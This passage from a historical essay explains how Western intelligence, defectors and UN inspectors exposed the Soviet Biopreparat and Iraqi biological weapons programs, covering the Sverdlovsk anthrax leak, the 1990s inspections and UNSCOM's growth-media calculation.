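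### Why the meat story was plausible

Soviet officials blamed tainted meat for the outbreak. In an article called "A Germ of Lying", published on 24 March 1980, the news agency Tass accused Washington of using a natural outbreak to speed up the arms race. Articles in Soviet medical, veterinary and legal journals later that year described anthrax among livestock south of the city and people who fell ill after eating the meat or touching the animals.

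Much of this was true. Anthrax had been present in the region's animals since before 1917, and sheep and cattle died of it that April. The public health campaign also fitted the story. Officials put up posters warning against uninspected meat, and guards at highway checkpoints confiscated and burned it. The doctors and inspectors who carried out these measures may well have believed in them. Cruder accounts also circulated. In October 1980, an observer in the city reported that people were still talking about a gas explosion that had killed 100.

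The CIA asked Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had long campaigned for a ban on germ weapons, to review its evidence. He was sceptical, partly because the intelligence was mostly secondhand accounts from Soviet doctors. A Russian-speaking American professor who had been living in Sverdlovsk that April told him he had noticed nothing unusual. Meselson had also helped investigate another American charge, that Soviet allies were spraying a toxin called "yellow rain" in Southeast Asia, and that charge did not hold up. Other scientists pointed out that even a real leak might have come from lawful defensive research.

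In 1986 Meselson went to Moscow and spoke to four physicians who had dealt with the outbreak. He told American officials afterwards that the Soviet story "seemed to hang together", though he did not find the explanation satisfactory and wanted to follow it up. The State Department thought he had not asked the tough questions. In April 1988 two of the physicians presented their case in the United States. They reported 96 cases, 79 intestinal and 17 on the skin, and 64 deaths, all from intestinal anthrax. They said so many of the dead were men because the head of the household got the largest portion of meat and because drinking had damaged men's stomachs. Meselson testified to the Senate in 1989 that the evidence supported the Soviet account.

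The scientists were right that the American case had gaps, but they should not have given weight to the coherence of a story told by people who controlled all the records. Sverdlovsk was closed to foreigners, and the KGB had confiscated the hospital files.

### Plotting the victims against the wind

Meselson's team finally reached the city in June 1992 and returned in August 1993. They needed to know who had died and where each person had been in early April 1979. They had a list of 68 dead that the Russian government had compiled from KGB records to compensate the families. The team checked this list against gravestones, hospital lists and pathologists' notes on 42 autopsies. The pathologists had also published evidence that the victims had inhaled the spores, which contradicted the meat story.

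To find out where people had been, the team interviewed relatives and friends of 43 of the dead, and nine survivors or their families. They then mapped 66 patients, including some survivors, placing most at their workplaces, and pensioners, night workers and people on holiday at their homes. Of the 66, 57 were in a strip about four kilometres long that ran from Compound 19 to the southern edge of the city. Three more lived in the strip but worked elsewhere. Of the remaining six, three had jobs that might have taken them there, such as driving a truck.

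Five of the victims helped to fix the date. They lived and worked in other parts of the city but had attended daytime classes for army reservists at Compound 32, a base next to Compound 19. The classes began on Monday 2 April, and the first person fell ill on 4 April. According to the city's airport records, the wind blew along the line of the strip from four in the morning until seven in the evening on 2 April, but at no other time between the start of the classes and the first illness. It blew that way in fewer than two per cent of the readings for the rest of the month.

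Livestock had died of anthrax along the same line, in six villages beyond the city, up to 50 kilometres downwind. The earliest of these deaths with a documented diagnosis came on 5 April, three days after the wind had passed over. This countered one of the better arguments for the tainted meat explanation, that the animals had died before the people. Some documents mention a sheep slaughtered in one village on 28 March and another that died on 3 April, but neither had a documented diagnosis.

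General Anatoly Kuntsevich, who chaired the Russian president's committee on chemical and biological disarmament, doubted that the base was the source. One objection was that a leak there should have caused far more cases nearby than further away. Meselson and colleagues replied that a cloud widens as it travels. They calculated that the dose along the centre of the plume fell 40-fold between 300 metres and three kilometres, but the total dose across its width fell only fourfold.

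They counted 66 deaths, far fewer than most of the early Western figures.

| Who gave the figure | When | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Émigré informant, as the CIA reported | October 1979 | 40 to 60 |
| Émigré newspaper in Frankfurt | Early 1980 | About 1,000 |
| US Air Force summary | About September 1980 | 200 to 2,000 |
| Soviet physicians visiting the United States | April 1988 | 64 |
| Russian compensation list | 1992 | 68 |
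| Meselson and colleagues | 1994 | 66 |

The team reduced the count from 68 to 66 by removing three people whose preserved tissue did not support a diagnosis of anthrax and adding one unidentified man. The Soviet physicians had therefore reported nearly the right number of deaths, although the cause they gave was false.

The study settled where the spores came from, but not what the base was doing with them. Meselson and colleagues estimated that between a few milligrams and nearly a gram had escaped, an amount that a laboratory doing defensive research might have held. The Defense Intelligence Agency had estimated up to ten kilograms. William Patrick, a veteran of the American weapons program, recalled that he and other experts "hooted" at the low estimate. Insiders later supported the American view of the base. Alibek said it produced anthrax on an industrial scale. He told Frontline, an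 American documentary series, that workers had forgotten to replace a filter in an exhaust system.

### A military accident that left Biopreparat hidden

Compound 19 belonged to the defence ministry, and in 1987 the Soviet Union declared its Sverdlovsk laboratory to other BWC members as a military one. Even someone who fully accepted the American account of the accident would have concluded only that the army was breaking the treaty in its own buildings, and would have had no reason to look at a pesticide works or a drug institute. The accident also enlarged the hidden civilian side of the program when production moved to Stepnogorsk.

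From 1984, the US government used its annual compliance reports to accuse the Soviet Union of violating the treaty. The Defense Intelligence Agency argued in a public 1986 report that the Soviet effort was too large for any peaceful or protective purpose. Wampler and Blanton judge that these accusations understated the problem, although many people at the time thought they were exaggerated.

### What Pasechnik disclosed

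Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed Biopreparat's Institute of Ultrapure Preparations in Leningrad, defected to Britain in 1989 while abroad on business. October is a much better supported date than March, which some accounts give. *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (Hoffman, 2010), which draws on Soviet documents and other records, dates the defection to late October. Christopher Davis of Britain's Defence Intelligence Staff, who debriefed Pasechnik, recalls in a Frontline interview (*Dr. Christopher Davis*) that Pasechnik arrived in the autumn.

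Pasechnik described a large civilian organisation, Biopreparat, that worked on weapons. In his first interview, in *The Cold War's Deadliest Secret* (Urban, 1993), he explained how it divided the work. His institute was in the middle of a city, so it left the dangerous bacteria to Obolensk, near Moscow, and used harmless vaccine strains to study how to make agents more effective for the military. A visitor could have mistaken its work for vaccine research. Pasechnik said nobody had told him the program's purpose directly. He had worked it out from top-secret documents, and he learned only after defecting that the program broke a treaty.

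Davis says that British intelligence already knew "quite a lot of the bones" of the Soviet program but lacked details about the weapons. The scale of the program's ambition shocked him. Analysts had been debating whether any Soviet program was meant for use on the battlefield or against whole populations. Pasechnik described work on plague, which spreads from person to person, and Davis concluded that at least a large part of the program was strategic, meaning it could decide the outcome of a war.

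The change in Western estimates is easiest to see in the number of sites. A classified American report of 1992 listed 16 known and suspected facilities, up from nine, and the number soon rose to 20. These counts suggest a smaller increase than is often claimed in print, where Pasechnik is said to have shown that the program was ten times larger than anyone had suspected. Other sources may also account for part of the increase. Pasechnik probably affected confidence in the estimates more than their size. David Kelly, a British weapons inspector, wrote in *The Trilateral Agreement* (2002) that both governments had an impressive collection of intelligence by the mid-1980s, but that senior policymakers took notice only after the defection.

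Pasechnik was still a single witness, who knew one institute directly and less about the others. He couldn't prove what happened in the military laboratories, and a determined sceptic could say he had mistaken defensive work for offensive work.

### Private pressure on Moscow

Soviet officials realised at once what Pasechnik could reveal. In December 1989 they decided to keep saying that the Sverdlovsk outbreak had natural causes. On 5 January 1990 the foreign ministry circulated a draft that proposed to tell the West that an investigation was under way and to exchange some information. Defence Minister Dmitri Yazov objected that this would contradict all earlier Soviet statements. By 11 January the foreign ministry had withdrawn the proposal, calling its own words "unfortunate ambiguous wording".

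The British and American governments did not go public either. President Bush did not mention the subject when he met Gorbachev at Malta in early December 1989. On 14 May 1990 the two countries' ambassadors delivered a confidential protest in Moscow. Three days later, Secretary of State James Baker handed Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze a paper in the back of a limousine. Bush raised the matter with Gorbachev at Camp David on 2 June, and Margaret Thatcher did so on 8 June. Gorbachev told Thatcher that the country apparently had facilities in this field, "but not quite in this direction", according to Hoffman's slides for a talk at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2011). On 1 August Shevardnadze told Baker that the Soviet Union had no biological weapons.

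The two governments kept quiet mainly because they wanted other things from Gorbachev, whose power was fading. Hoffman lists the future of Germany among that winter's urgent questions. Davis adds that leaders in both countries hoped a private approach would make it easier for Moscow to confess. They promised not to criticize Moscow publicly if it dealt with the problem. Later they worried about weakening Yeltsin. In August 1992, the British foreign secretary, Douglas Hurd, and the American diplomat Lawrence Eagleburger complained in a private letter that parts of the program were continuing, and suggested that Yeltsin did not know.

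Private pressure secured the first visits after years of public accusation had failed to. But more than fourteen months passed between Pasechnik's defection and the first inspection. Leitenberg cites a Russian newspaper report that staff used the time after he left to remove special equipment from the standby plants, destroying some of it and storing some elsewhere. They allegedly destroyed documents as well.

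### The visits of January 1991

A British and American team spent two weeks at four Biopreparat institutes in January 1991: Pasechnik's former institute in Leningrad, the immunology institute at Chekhov, and those at Obolensk and Koltsovo. Diplomats had agreed in advance on the sites, the length of each visit and the rules for recording. The hosts insisted on taking any photographs themselves and filled much of the time with speeches. The visitors could not examine documents, and the two sides argued about taking samples.

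At the immunology institute, Davis noticed weapons on the guardroom wall. At Obolensk, officials refused the team entry to the plague laboratories and some test chambers, citing quarantine rules. The team did get into one large steel chamber, where the light did not work. When a colleague handed Davis a small torch, a Soviet official seized his hand and held it for several minutes, apparently because he thought the torch was a secret sampling device. Davis then saw heavy dents on the inside of the door, as explosive tests would leave. His hosts said the door had fitted badly and workmen had used a hammer on it.

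At Koltsovo, technicians admitted to research on smallpox, and senior officials then denied it. The staff kept the group waiting for about an hour while they telephoned for instructions. They said that a system for tracking how airborne particles move over towns and countryside was for studying factory pollution. In Leningrad, staff said that the test chambers were for agricultural projects and that enclosed milling machines were for grinding salt.

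Some of these explanations could have been true individually, since scientists do study pollution and factories do grind salt. They were much less believable together, because each covered a different piece of equipment and all the pieces made sense in one weapons program. When a civilian explanation failed, the hosts said the work was defensive. This was the strongest explanation they had left, since a defensive laboratory may test how germs spread through the air, but it did not explain why the staff had first denied running such tests.

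The team found no weapon and no physical proof. The official reports are still classified, according to Kelly, so the public account depends on the memories of people from the visiting side. Davis and Kelly agree on the main points, but no Soviet participant's version is available to compare with theirs.

In December 1991 a Soviet team toured four American sites, three of which had been part of the US weapons program. They saw decaying bunkers and derelict filling lines, and claimed that the United States was keeping a weapons capability in reserve. Davis thinks some of the visitors were persuaded that the American program had ended, but the others' view prevailed in Moscow.

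### Yeltsin's admission and Alibek's evidence

Boris Yeltsin had been the Communist Party chief in the Sverdlovsk region in 1979, and believed that the KGB and the army had lied to him about the outbreak there. In January 1992, as president of Russia, he spoke publicly of "a lag in implementing" the BWC. In February he told Bush privately that the American accusations were right and that Sverdlovsk had been a weapons accident. On 11 April he issued a decree banning any work that breached the treaty, and on 27 May a newspaper quoted him as saying that the KGB had admitted the outbreak had a military cause.

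Yeltsin stood to gain from blaming the old regime, and he needed American help. The US Senate had made aid for destroying Russian weapons conditional on progress towards complying with arms control treaties. Still, he was a head of government confessing to a serious breach by his state's predecessor. Russian diplomats then filed a declaration with the United Nations that confirmed offensive work at several sites, including Leningrad, Obolensk and Koltsovo. American officials complained that it was incomplete, and in some respects less informative than the Soviet declaration of 1988.

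Ken Alibek left Biopreparat in 1992 after seventeen years and fled to the United States. Alibek and Handelman write that his debriefings gave American officials their first comprehensive picture of the program. Unlike Pasechnik, who had run a single research institute, he could explain how research, standby capacity and wartime planning fitted together. According to *Bioweapons from Russia* (Issues in Science and Technology, 1999), he also gave staff numbers for each participating ministry. His totals varied between accounts.

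After 1992, the claim that Biopreparat as a whole was a peaceful civilian enterprise was no longer credible. Two senior insiders had described the same weapons program, inspectors had seen equipment consistent with their accounts, and the Russian president had admitted the program existed. It was still uncertain whether the work had stopped.

### The visits of 1993 and 1994

In September 1992 the United States, Britain and Russia signed a joint statement known as the Trilateral Agreement. Russia said it had ended offensive research and closed its test site. It agreed to let visitors into any non-military biological site on 24 hours' notice, as long as they respected commercial secrets. The three countries would later negotiate access to military sites.

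In November 1992, Western observers attended a Russian inquiry into Pasechnik's old institute. They ended up asking the questions while the Russian investigators watched, and the inquiry found nothing wrong with the current work. Visits to four sites followed, on 5 to 16 October 1993 and 10 to 21 January 1994, according to UK Parliament records. The minister declined to name the sites, citing commercial confidentiality, but Kelly lists them as Pokrov and Berdsk in October, and Omutninsk and Obolensk in January.

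At Pokrov, Berdsk and Omutninsk the teams saw large production lines in hardened buildings, chambers for testing airborne germs, and space for weapon-filling lines. The safety containment was stricter than the current work needed. These features were better evidence than the staff's answers in 1991 because they were built into the plants and were hard to explain by any civilian product. American officials spoke of a "substantial infrastructure with no commercial purpose". The finding supported the accounts of past preparation for war, but it could not show that anyone meant to use the plants again, since a poor country might have left unwanted buildings standing.

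The main dispute was over where each site ended. Berdsk and Omutninsk shared their grounds with other organisations that the visitors wanted to see. The Russians defined each site by its legal owner and offered access to the neighbours only if the visitors gave up another of their four visits. They also denied that Pokrov had any connection with a nearby research institute. If a state can choose how to divide a compound among legal owners, it can use such a rule to keep inspectors out of the most important building.

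Russian teams made return visits in February and March 1994. They chose an American government laboratory for animal diseases, two sites owned by the drug company Pfizer, and Evans Medical in Liverpool. Pfizer was so worried about its trade secrets that Vice-President Al Gore had to intervene before it would let the visitors in. Kelly thinks the visits were unlikely to harm the company, but the episode alarmed the American drug industry for years. The Russians suspected Evans Medical of making anthrax, but it had packaged anthrax vaccine for British troops. With help from government advisers, the company gave the visitors the access they asked for and showed that it had done nothing forbidden.

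That April, Radio Moscow reported that Pfizer was making biological weapons. Russian officials then claimed that American drug companies were keeping standby capacity for the U.S. government, and gave this as a reason for delaying access to Russia's military laboratories.

The process stopped over those laboratories. A working group met in London in April 1994 and in Moscow that September to discuss, among other things, rules for visiting them, but there were no further visits. In May 1995 Russia agreed in principle to open the military sites that August, but by May 1996 it had let nobody in. The imbalance in sites also strained the process, since Russia had many more sites of concern than its partners and equal numbers of visits could never have covered them. Kelly argues that Russia was unwilling to give a full account of the Soviet program or of what it had inherited. The record of refusals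 supports him, though the Pfizer dispute made it easier for Russian officials to present the delay as a quarrel about fairness.

### The later denials

Official denials continued even in 1992, the year of Yeltsin's confession. The General Staff directorate responsible for biological defence said that year that all work on biological weapons had ended in 1975. In December, Mark Urban filmed at the Leningrad institute, which the foreign ministry had already named as part of the offensive program. Its new director told Urban that the institute had never had any direct contact with making such weapons, but another scientist there whispered to Urban not to believe the director.

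In 1998 Lieutenant General Valentin Yevstigneyev, deputy head of the defence ministry's directorate for nuclear, chemical and biological matters, offered a new account of Sverdlovsk. He said he had compared three explanations by computer, and that sabotage meant to discredit the institute had scored highest. He argued that nobody on the base had fallen ill, and that a single release would have killed all its victims within two or three days. Meselson and colleagues had already published evidence against both points. Five people on the list of the dead had lived in Compound 19, and some monkeys in experiments fell ill as late as 90 days after exposure.

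According to Zilinskas, senior officials under Vladimir Putin have gone back to saying that the Soviet program was purely defensive and broke no international law. The Russian government now says it has no stockpile of biological weapons and does not illegally develop or produce them, according to NTI's *Russia Biological Overview*. The military institutes were still closed to outsiders when Zilinskas wrote in 2016.

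## How inspectors broke Iraq's cover story

Western governments learned what Biopreparat was from insiders who defected. In Iraq, UN inspectors concluded that the state had made germ weapons before any Iraqi official admitted it, mainly by comparing what the country had bought with what they could find there. The inspectors worked for UNSCOM, which the UN Security Council created after the 1991 Gulf War to find and remove Iraq's banned weapons. Iraq's germ weapons program was far smaller than the Soviet one. Smithson (2025), in *Factors in illicit bioweapons programs*, estimates that about 500 people worked on it. It probably cost tens of millions of dollars, according to *The Biological Weapons Programme*, a history by UNSCOM's successor, UNMOVIC.

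### From a failed institute to Al Hakam

Iraq signed the BWC on 11 May 1972 but did not ratify it until 19 June 1991, and did so then because the ceasefire terms required it, as Smithson notes in *Annotation for Germ Gambits*. Until then it had not accepted the treaty's obligations in full. It had been a party to the Geneva Protocol since 1931, but that treaty bans the use of biological weapons, not their development or possession.

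Iraq's government founded its first institute for biological weapons in 1974. The Al Hazen Ibn Al Haitham Institute officially belonged to the Ministry of Higher Education, but the security services controlled it. It achieved little, and the government closed it around the end of 1978 and jailed some of the staff for exaggerating their results. Iraq later said that this failed effort had no connection with the weapons program that followed, but UNMOVIC found that at least five of the institute's researchers had contributed to that program. Iraq also admitted that other state bodies had kept buying equipment in the institute's name after it closed.

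The security services had a laboratory near the old institute at Salman Pak, south-east of Baghdad. Officially it did forensic work and tested food and water. It also had an incinerator and a chamber for exposing animals to airborne substances, and UNMOVIC thought neither belonged in a food-testing laboratory.

In 1983 the defence minister approved biological research at Muthanna, the country's main chemical weapons complex, which operated under the name State Establishment for Pesticide Production. Work began in 1985 under Rihab Taha, a microbiologist who had recently earned a British doctorate. Two years later a new director decided that biological and chemical work should not share a site, and Taha's group moved to Salman Pak to join the Technical Research Centre. The centre reported directly to Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the head of his special security apparatus.

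The Centre started to take over civilian plants, including a disused pilot plant at Al Taji for single-cell protein, an animal feed made from microbes. It made its first larger batches of agent there in 1988, while it was building a dedicated factory, Al Hakam, in the desert 60 kilometres from Baghdad. Iraq dated the decision to build Al Hakam to 24 March 1988, which gave the project its number, 324. UNMOVIC suspected that planning began a year or two earlier. The main production buildings were up by September 1988.

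After Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, Kamel ordered more production and the Centre acquired two more civilian sites. The agriculture ministry handed over its foot-and-mouth vaccine plant at Daura free of charge, apparently on the understanding that it would go on making vaccine. But the Centre stopped vaccine production and built a few brick walls to separate the weapons area. At Al Fudaliyah, an agricultural and water research centre, it hardly had to change the buildings.

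| Site | Civilian or lawful label | Part in the weapons program | Outside suspicion before July 1995 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muthanna | Pesticides | First research, 1985–87; later the filling of weapons | Known for chemical weapons; UNSCOM suspected biological work too |
| Salman Pak | Forensic and food-safety laboratory | Research, animal tests and small-scale production | Bombed in 1991; Iraq then admitted to military research |
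| Al Hakam | None at first; animal feed protein and biopesticide from 1991 | Main production plant | Inspectors had doubts from their first visit |
| Daura | Foot-and-mouth vaccine | Wartime production, 1990–91 | Inspectors thought it legitimate |
| Al Fudaliyah | Agricultural and water research | Production of one toxin in 1990 | Inspectors did not know of its role |

Iraq later said it had filled 157 bombs and 25 missile warheads by mid-January 1991. It destroyed them in secret that year, although the Security Council had ordered it to hand such weapons over.

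### What foreign governments and suppliers knew

Foreign companies had designed and largely built the chemical complex at Muthanna, and their staff there could see what it was. Its exposure led other countries to tighten their trade controls. According to UNMOVIC's *Biological Weapons Programme of Iraq*, Iraq used no foreign contractors at Al Hakam and bought equipment in the names of other organisations.

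This worked against foreign intelligence. Western governments did not identify Al Hakam before the war, so coalition aircraft did not bomb it. Of the five sites the Centre had used, they bombed only Salman Pak. They also bombed two other places on suspicion, a baby milk factory and a veterinary vaccine company at Abu Ghraib. The second suspicion had some basis, since the veterinary laboratories there had supplied fermenters for Al Hakam, but the fermenters had been moved more than two years before. After the war, governments gave UNSCOM a list of further suspect sites. The list omitted Al Hakam, Daura and Al Fudaliyah, and the inspectors found that none of the sites on it had been part of the program.

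Suppliers knew more, but only about their own sales. In 1988 the British company Oxoid sold Iraq about 40 tonnes of growth media, the nutrients in which laboratories grow microbes. The health ministry was the named customer, but Taha's group received the goods. Other European companies sold fermenters and test chambers. Culture collections in the United States and France sent anthrax strains. According to Smithson, an Iraqi trade agency, the Technical and Scientific Materials Import Division, supported such purchases with cover stories about hospitals and biopesticides.

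Export officials did block some sales by refusing licences, including sales of large fermenters and specialised dryers that Iraq tried to buy abroad in 1988. The refusals slowed the program, but nobody followed them up far enough to find the factory that needed the machines. Iraq instead equipped Al Hakam from its own veterinary laboratories and the protein plant at Al Taji.

### A civilian story invented in 1991

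Al Hakam had no civilian cover while Iraq was building it, because the whole site was secret. In April 1991, after a briefing from Taha, Saddam Hussein approved converting it to produce biopesticide and single-cell protein as a cover story. That month Iraq told the UN that it had no biological weapons, and in May it declared Al Hakam as a lawful biological plant, which is how UNSCOM learned of the site.

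Before the first biological inspection, staff cleaned the production sites, removed records and rearranged equipment. In August 1991 Iraq admitted to military research at Salman Pak but nothing more. For almost four years it claimed that ten people had done a little research and written ten papers. To protect the story, Taha made scientists sign a document accepting that they would be executed if they revealed what the program had achieved.

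As in the Soviet Union, officials could fall back on a limited admission of military research. But unlike the Soviet plants, Al Hakam had not spent years making real civilian goods. Iraq could not show inspectors any document from the time of construction that described the site as a civilian project. Nor could it produce any public announcement of what it now called one of the largest protein plants in the world, according to the United Nations' *Report of the Secretary-General on the status of the implementation* (1995), which set out UNSCOM's findings that April.

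The cover did become more real with time. According to *Biological Warfare* (2004), a report by the Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched the country after the 2003 invasion, Al Hakam made roughly 40 tonnes of biopesticide a year from 1992. Farmers disliked the product because they had to sprinkle it by hand on each plant. Iraq also greatly enlarged the site between 1992 and 1994, while inspections were under way. The plant's chief technician later claimed that the biopesticide line could have switched to anthrax within a week, which would have made it standby weapons capacity. The Survey Group judged that Iraq meant to keep the ability to make biological weapons in those years, but it found no evidence that the biopesticide work itself was meant to preserve weapons skills.

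### What the early inspections missed

When inspectors first visited Al Hakam in September 1991, they found air-defence units around the site, some buildings that looked like bunkers, and wide gaps between the different areas. Iraq had built it hurriedly in an isolated place, partly with equipment from elsewhere, and the economic case for making protein there was weak. The inspectors suspected that it was meant to be the next stage of a weapons program, but did not realise that it had already produced thousands of litres of agent.

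Inspectors took samples from the equipment, and the one laboratory that analysed them found nothing. UNMOVIC later concluded that inspectors should have sampled more widely and used more than one laboratory. After such a thorough clean-up, though, a negative result was weak evidence of innocence.

The inspectors also put too much weight on safety features. Al Hakam's production buildings had so little protection against leaks that experts used to Western standards assumed nobody would grow dangerous microbes in them. Iraq later explained that it had accepted the risk. In 1994 one inspection team reported that neither Al Hakam nor the Daura plant could produce biological weapons. The report "infuriated" some members of the same team, according to a former UNSCOM official cited in CBW Events.

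Daura was harder to judge because it really was a vaccine plant. A foreign company had designed it for vaccine and handed it over complete, and inspectors who visited between 1991 and 1995 saw no change to the original design. They noted it could make weapons agents but concluded it was legitimate. Inspectors took extensive samples from its equipment only after Iraq confessed.

Inspectors also handled some of the biological weapons without recognizing them. In October 1991 UN chemical inspectors supervised the destruction of dozens of empty bombs that Iraq had made for biological agents. Some had black stripes and an unusual lining, but the inspectors accepted them as part of the chemical arsenal. In 1992 they counted the fragments of biological missile warheads as fragments of chemical warheads. Iraq had by then admitted to having chemical weapons, which helped it hide the biological ones.

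UNSCOM made only one limited visit to Al Hakam in 1992 and another in 1993. Regular monitoring began in 1994.

### The growth media calculation

In the autumn of 1994, UNSCOM reviewed everything it knew about the program and tried to compile a material balance, which compares what a country acquired with what it used, lost or still has. Growth media suited this method well because growing bacteria in bulk requires a nutrient, and Iraq had bought its media from foreign sellers who had records.

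The Import Division had brought in nearly 39,000 kilograms of growth media in 1988. Inspectors found about 22,000 kilograms still in store, which left 17,000 missing. Iraq said it had bought the media for hospital laboratories, which use it to identify infections. But by Iraq's own figures, all its hospitals together used less than 200 kilograms a year, so the missing media would have lasted them at least 85 years.

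Gabriele Kraatz-Wadsack, who ran biological monitoring for UNSCOM, later gave somewhat higher figures, which appear in The Trench's *Biological weapon monitoring in Iraq*. Her figures are probably higher because she counted all imports before 1991 and UNSCOM had evidence of further purchases in 1989 and 1990.

| | Imports of 1988 only | All imports before 1991 |
|---|---|---|
| Imported | 39 tonnes | 42 tonnes |
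| Found by inspectors | 22 tonnes | 22 tonnes |
| Missing | 17 tonnes | 20 tonnes |
| Hospital use per year | Under 0.2 tonnes | Under 0.2 tonnes |
| Hospital supply that the missing media represent | At least 85 years | At least 100 years |

The result depends on Iraq's hospital figures, which UNSCOM called imprecise and changing, but even a large error in them would not have made the cover story plausible. If the hospitals had used ten times as much as Iraq reported, the missing 17 tonnes would still have been more than eight years' supply, and the manufacturer guaranteed the product for only four to five years.

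Iraq said the quantity was a one-time mistake, but the packaging made this hard to believe. Media spoil quickly once opened, so hospitals buy them in packs of a kilogram or less. These had come in drums of 25 to 100 kilograms. Iraq had also imported only a few types in bulk, and not the ones hospitals used most. The health ministry had kept up its normal small orders through its own import office. It bought a few kilograms of two kinds of media months after the Import Division had bought more than two tonnes of the same kinds.

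Iraq then said it had sent the missing drums to provincial hospitals in 1989 and that rioters had destroyed them, along with the paperwork, after the war. By this account, every missing drum had gone to a region that later had riots, and none to quiet ones such as Baghdad. Iraq had not tried to resupply the hospitals, though it still had tonnes more in good condition. Officials produced documents to prove the deliveries, but later admitted they had "recreated" those documents.

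The calculation ruled out the innocent explanation for the growth media, so Iraq had to offer a new one that inspectors could test. UNSCOM could do this without finding a hidden stock, because it needed only a purchase total that Iraq did not control and a realistic figure for civilian demand. The calculation could not show what had grown in the media, where, or whether anyone had put it into a weapon.

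### A feed plant with the wrong features

UNSCOM tested Al Hakam's story in a similar way, by asking what an animal feed plant needs. Making single-cell protein for feed involves no infectious material, yet the building that Iraq called an animal house had costly filters on both the incoming and the outgoing air. Iraq said the filters were meant to stop animal diseases from spreading. A building for feeding trials had no use for them, but they made sense for experiments with infected animals.

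The potential supplier told UNSCOM that Iraq had also ordered a similar system for the laboratory building. Iraq denied it. When inspectors asked for the building's ventilation plan, officials said that page had gone missing.

In the early inspections, inspectors had cleared the production buildings because they had too few safety features, but they now suspected the animal house because it had too many. Both times, they judged the buildings against what a careful Western plant would look like. The second inference was sounder because a builder may leave out an expensive precaution to save money but is unlikely to pay for one that the stated product does not require.

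Supplier records gave the inspectors evidence that Iraq could not remove or alter. They showed that Iraq had falsified end-user certificates, the forms on which buyers state where goods will go. It had named another site and another organisation on the certificates for a fermenter and for spare parts. A supplier also confirmed that the Import Division had tried to order virulent anthrax strains, which Iraq flatly denied.

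UNSCOM used a single record of Iraq's purchase of four filling machines to draw out a series of answers. Officials first said that the machines had been for a biopesticide project at Salman Pak, but Iraq had never declared such a project. They then said that bombing had destroyed the machines, but they could produce no scrap. Iraq had also told inspectors earlier that staff had moved all the equipment out of Salman Pak before the air war and lost none of it.

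From December 1994, UNSCOM carried out a series of intrusive inspections and audited ten priority sites. Teams asked staff about their jobs, who reported to whom and what each plant made, and examined the records of the organizations that imported and maintained equipment. Staff were unlikely to confess, because they had signed pledges that put their lives at stake. Nasser Hindawi, a senior microbiologist in the program, said in 2003 that he had been instructed to call Al Hakam peaceful, and that "the inspectors were not fooled". The interviews were more useful for details that inspectors could compare with invoices, plans and other people's answers.

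UNSCOM put its conclusions to Iraq in February 1995, though it is a little unclear how sure it was by then. The April 1995 UN report described only a "high risk" that Iraq had bought the missing items, and partly used them, to produce agents. In an October 1996 UN report, quoted by Britain's official Iraq Inquiry into the 2003 war, UNSCOM said it had reached the "unequivocal conclusion" that Iraq had produced biological weapons, but it wrote this after Iraq had confessed. The inspectors probably believed in early 1995 that there had been a weapons program, but they had much better evidence of unexplained purchases than of finished weapons.

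### The admission of July 1995

Iraq admitted on 1 July 1995 that it had run an offensive program and produced large quantities of two agents at Al Hakam. Hussein Kamel, whose defection many accounts credit with exposing the program, did not leave Baghdad until 7 August.

In March Iraq still claimed a small defensive program with ten staff, in a declaration so far from the evidence that UNSCOM saw no point in checking it. At the end of May officials refused to meet the biological experts who had come to Baghdad with Rolf Ekéus, UNSCOM's chairman. The United Nations' *Ninth report of the Executive Chairman of the Special Commission* (1995) records that Tariq Aziz, the deputy prime minister, offered to deal with the biological question in late June if UNSCOM declared the chemical and missile files closed and the IAEA closed the nuclear one. Aziz said openly that Iraq cooperated only to get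 economic sanctions lifted.

Ekéus reported that most of the work on missiles and chemical weapons was complete, though he did not close the files. He also told the Security Council that supplier governments had sent further documents on the biological purchases. On 30 June Aziz said the report was positive enough for Iraq to go ahead, and Iraq made the admission the next day.

UNMOVIC attributes the admission to the pressure of the investigation, including the evidence about growth media. Aziz's bargaining suggests that sanctions mattered just as much. The evidence made the old story useless, and the hope of resuming trade gave Iraq a reason to replace it. Under only one of these pressures, Iraq might well have held out longer.

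The new story was also false, since Iraq denied ever putting the agents into weapons. A UN team read the draft declaration in July and noticed that every gap hid either weapons or links to the military. The team also suspected that Iraq had adjusted its production figures to account for the missing media. A material balance has this weakness because a suspect who knows the total can invent a use that fits it. The team advised Iraq not to submit the declaration, but Iraq submitted it on 4 August.

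### What Kamel's defection added

Before Kamel left, Iraq had threatened to stop all cooperation unless the Security Council moved towards lifting sanctions by 31 August, and Aziz repeated the threat to Ekéus on 5 August. Kamel reached Jordan on 8 August. Within a week Iraq had invited Ekéus back, dropped the deadline and accused Kamel of hiding information from his own government.

On 17 August Iraqi officials told Ekéus that the 4 August declaration was no longer valid. They admitted for the first time that Iraq had filled bombs and missile warheads, and they named more agents and sites, including Daura. The details are in UNSCOM's half-yearly report that October, the United Nations' *Report of the Secretary-General on the status of the implementation* (1995).

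Three days later Ekéus complained in public that Iraq had not handed over any documents. Shortly afterwards an Iraqi general suggested that he stop at a farm on the way to the airfield. In a locked chicken house there, his team found boxes with more than half a million pages, as well as microfiches, videotapes and computer disks. Most of the material concerned Iraq's nuclear work, but a large amount dealt with the other programs.

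The find disproved Iraq's claim that it had destroyed all its records, but the collection was clearly incomplete. The defence ministry's archives and papers from the headquarters of the military industries were missing. Officials said the farm belonged to Kamel, which suited their story that he alone had been hiding things.

Ekéus met Kamel in Amman after these events, on the evening of 22 August. UNSCOM/IAEA's *Note for the File* on the three-hour conversation shows that Kamel added little on biology. He said there had been a few biological missile warheads, and agreed when Ekéus suggested 25, the number Iraq had given Ekéus five days earlier. Kamel called it a joke to say that he had been responsible for the concealment or that the documents had been hidden on his farm.

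Kamel's statements about the weapons themselves turned out to be more important. Asked whether Iraq had destroyed its biological weapons and agents, he answered that "nothing remained". He was vague about when, saying first that it happened after the inspectors' visits had started and then that it happened before they came. The note is an UNSCOM official's record of answers Kamel gave through an interpreter, not a transcript. He seems to have been right about the destruction. The Iraq Survey Group judged in 2004 that Iraq had apparently destroyed its undeclared weapons in 1991 and 1992, and probably the remaining bulk agent as well.

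The defection therefore had most of its effect before Kamel told the inspectors anything. Iraqi leaders had to assume that he would reveal everything, so they tried to disclose it before he did. Without the defection, UNSCOM might have waited a long time for proof that Iraq had filled weapons with biological agents, because the weapons were gone and the inspectors had mistaken their remains for those of chemical weapons.

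### Four years with unusual powers

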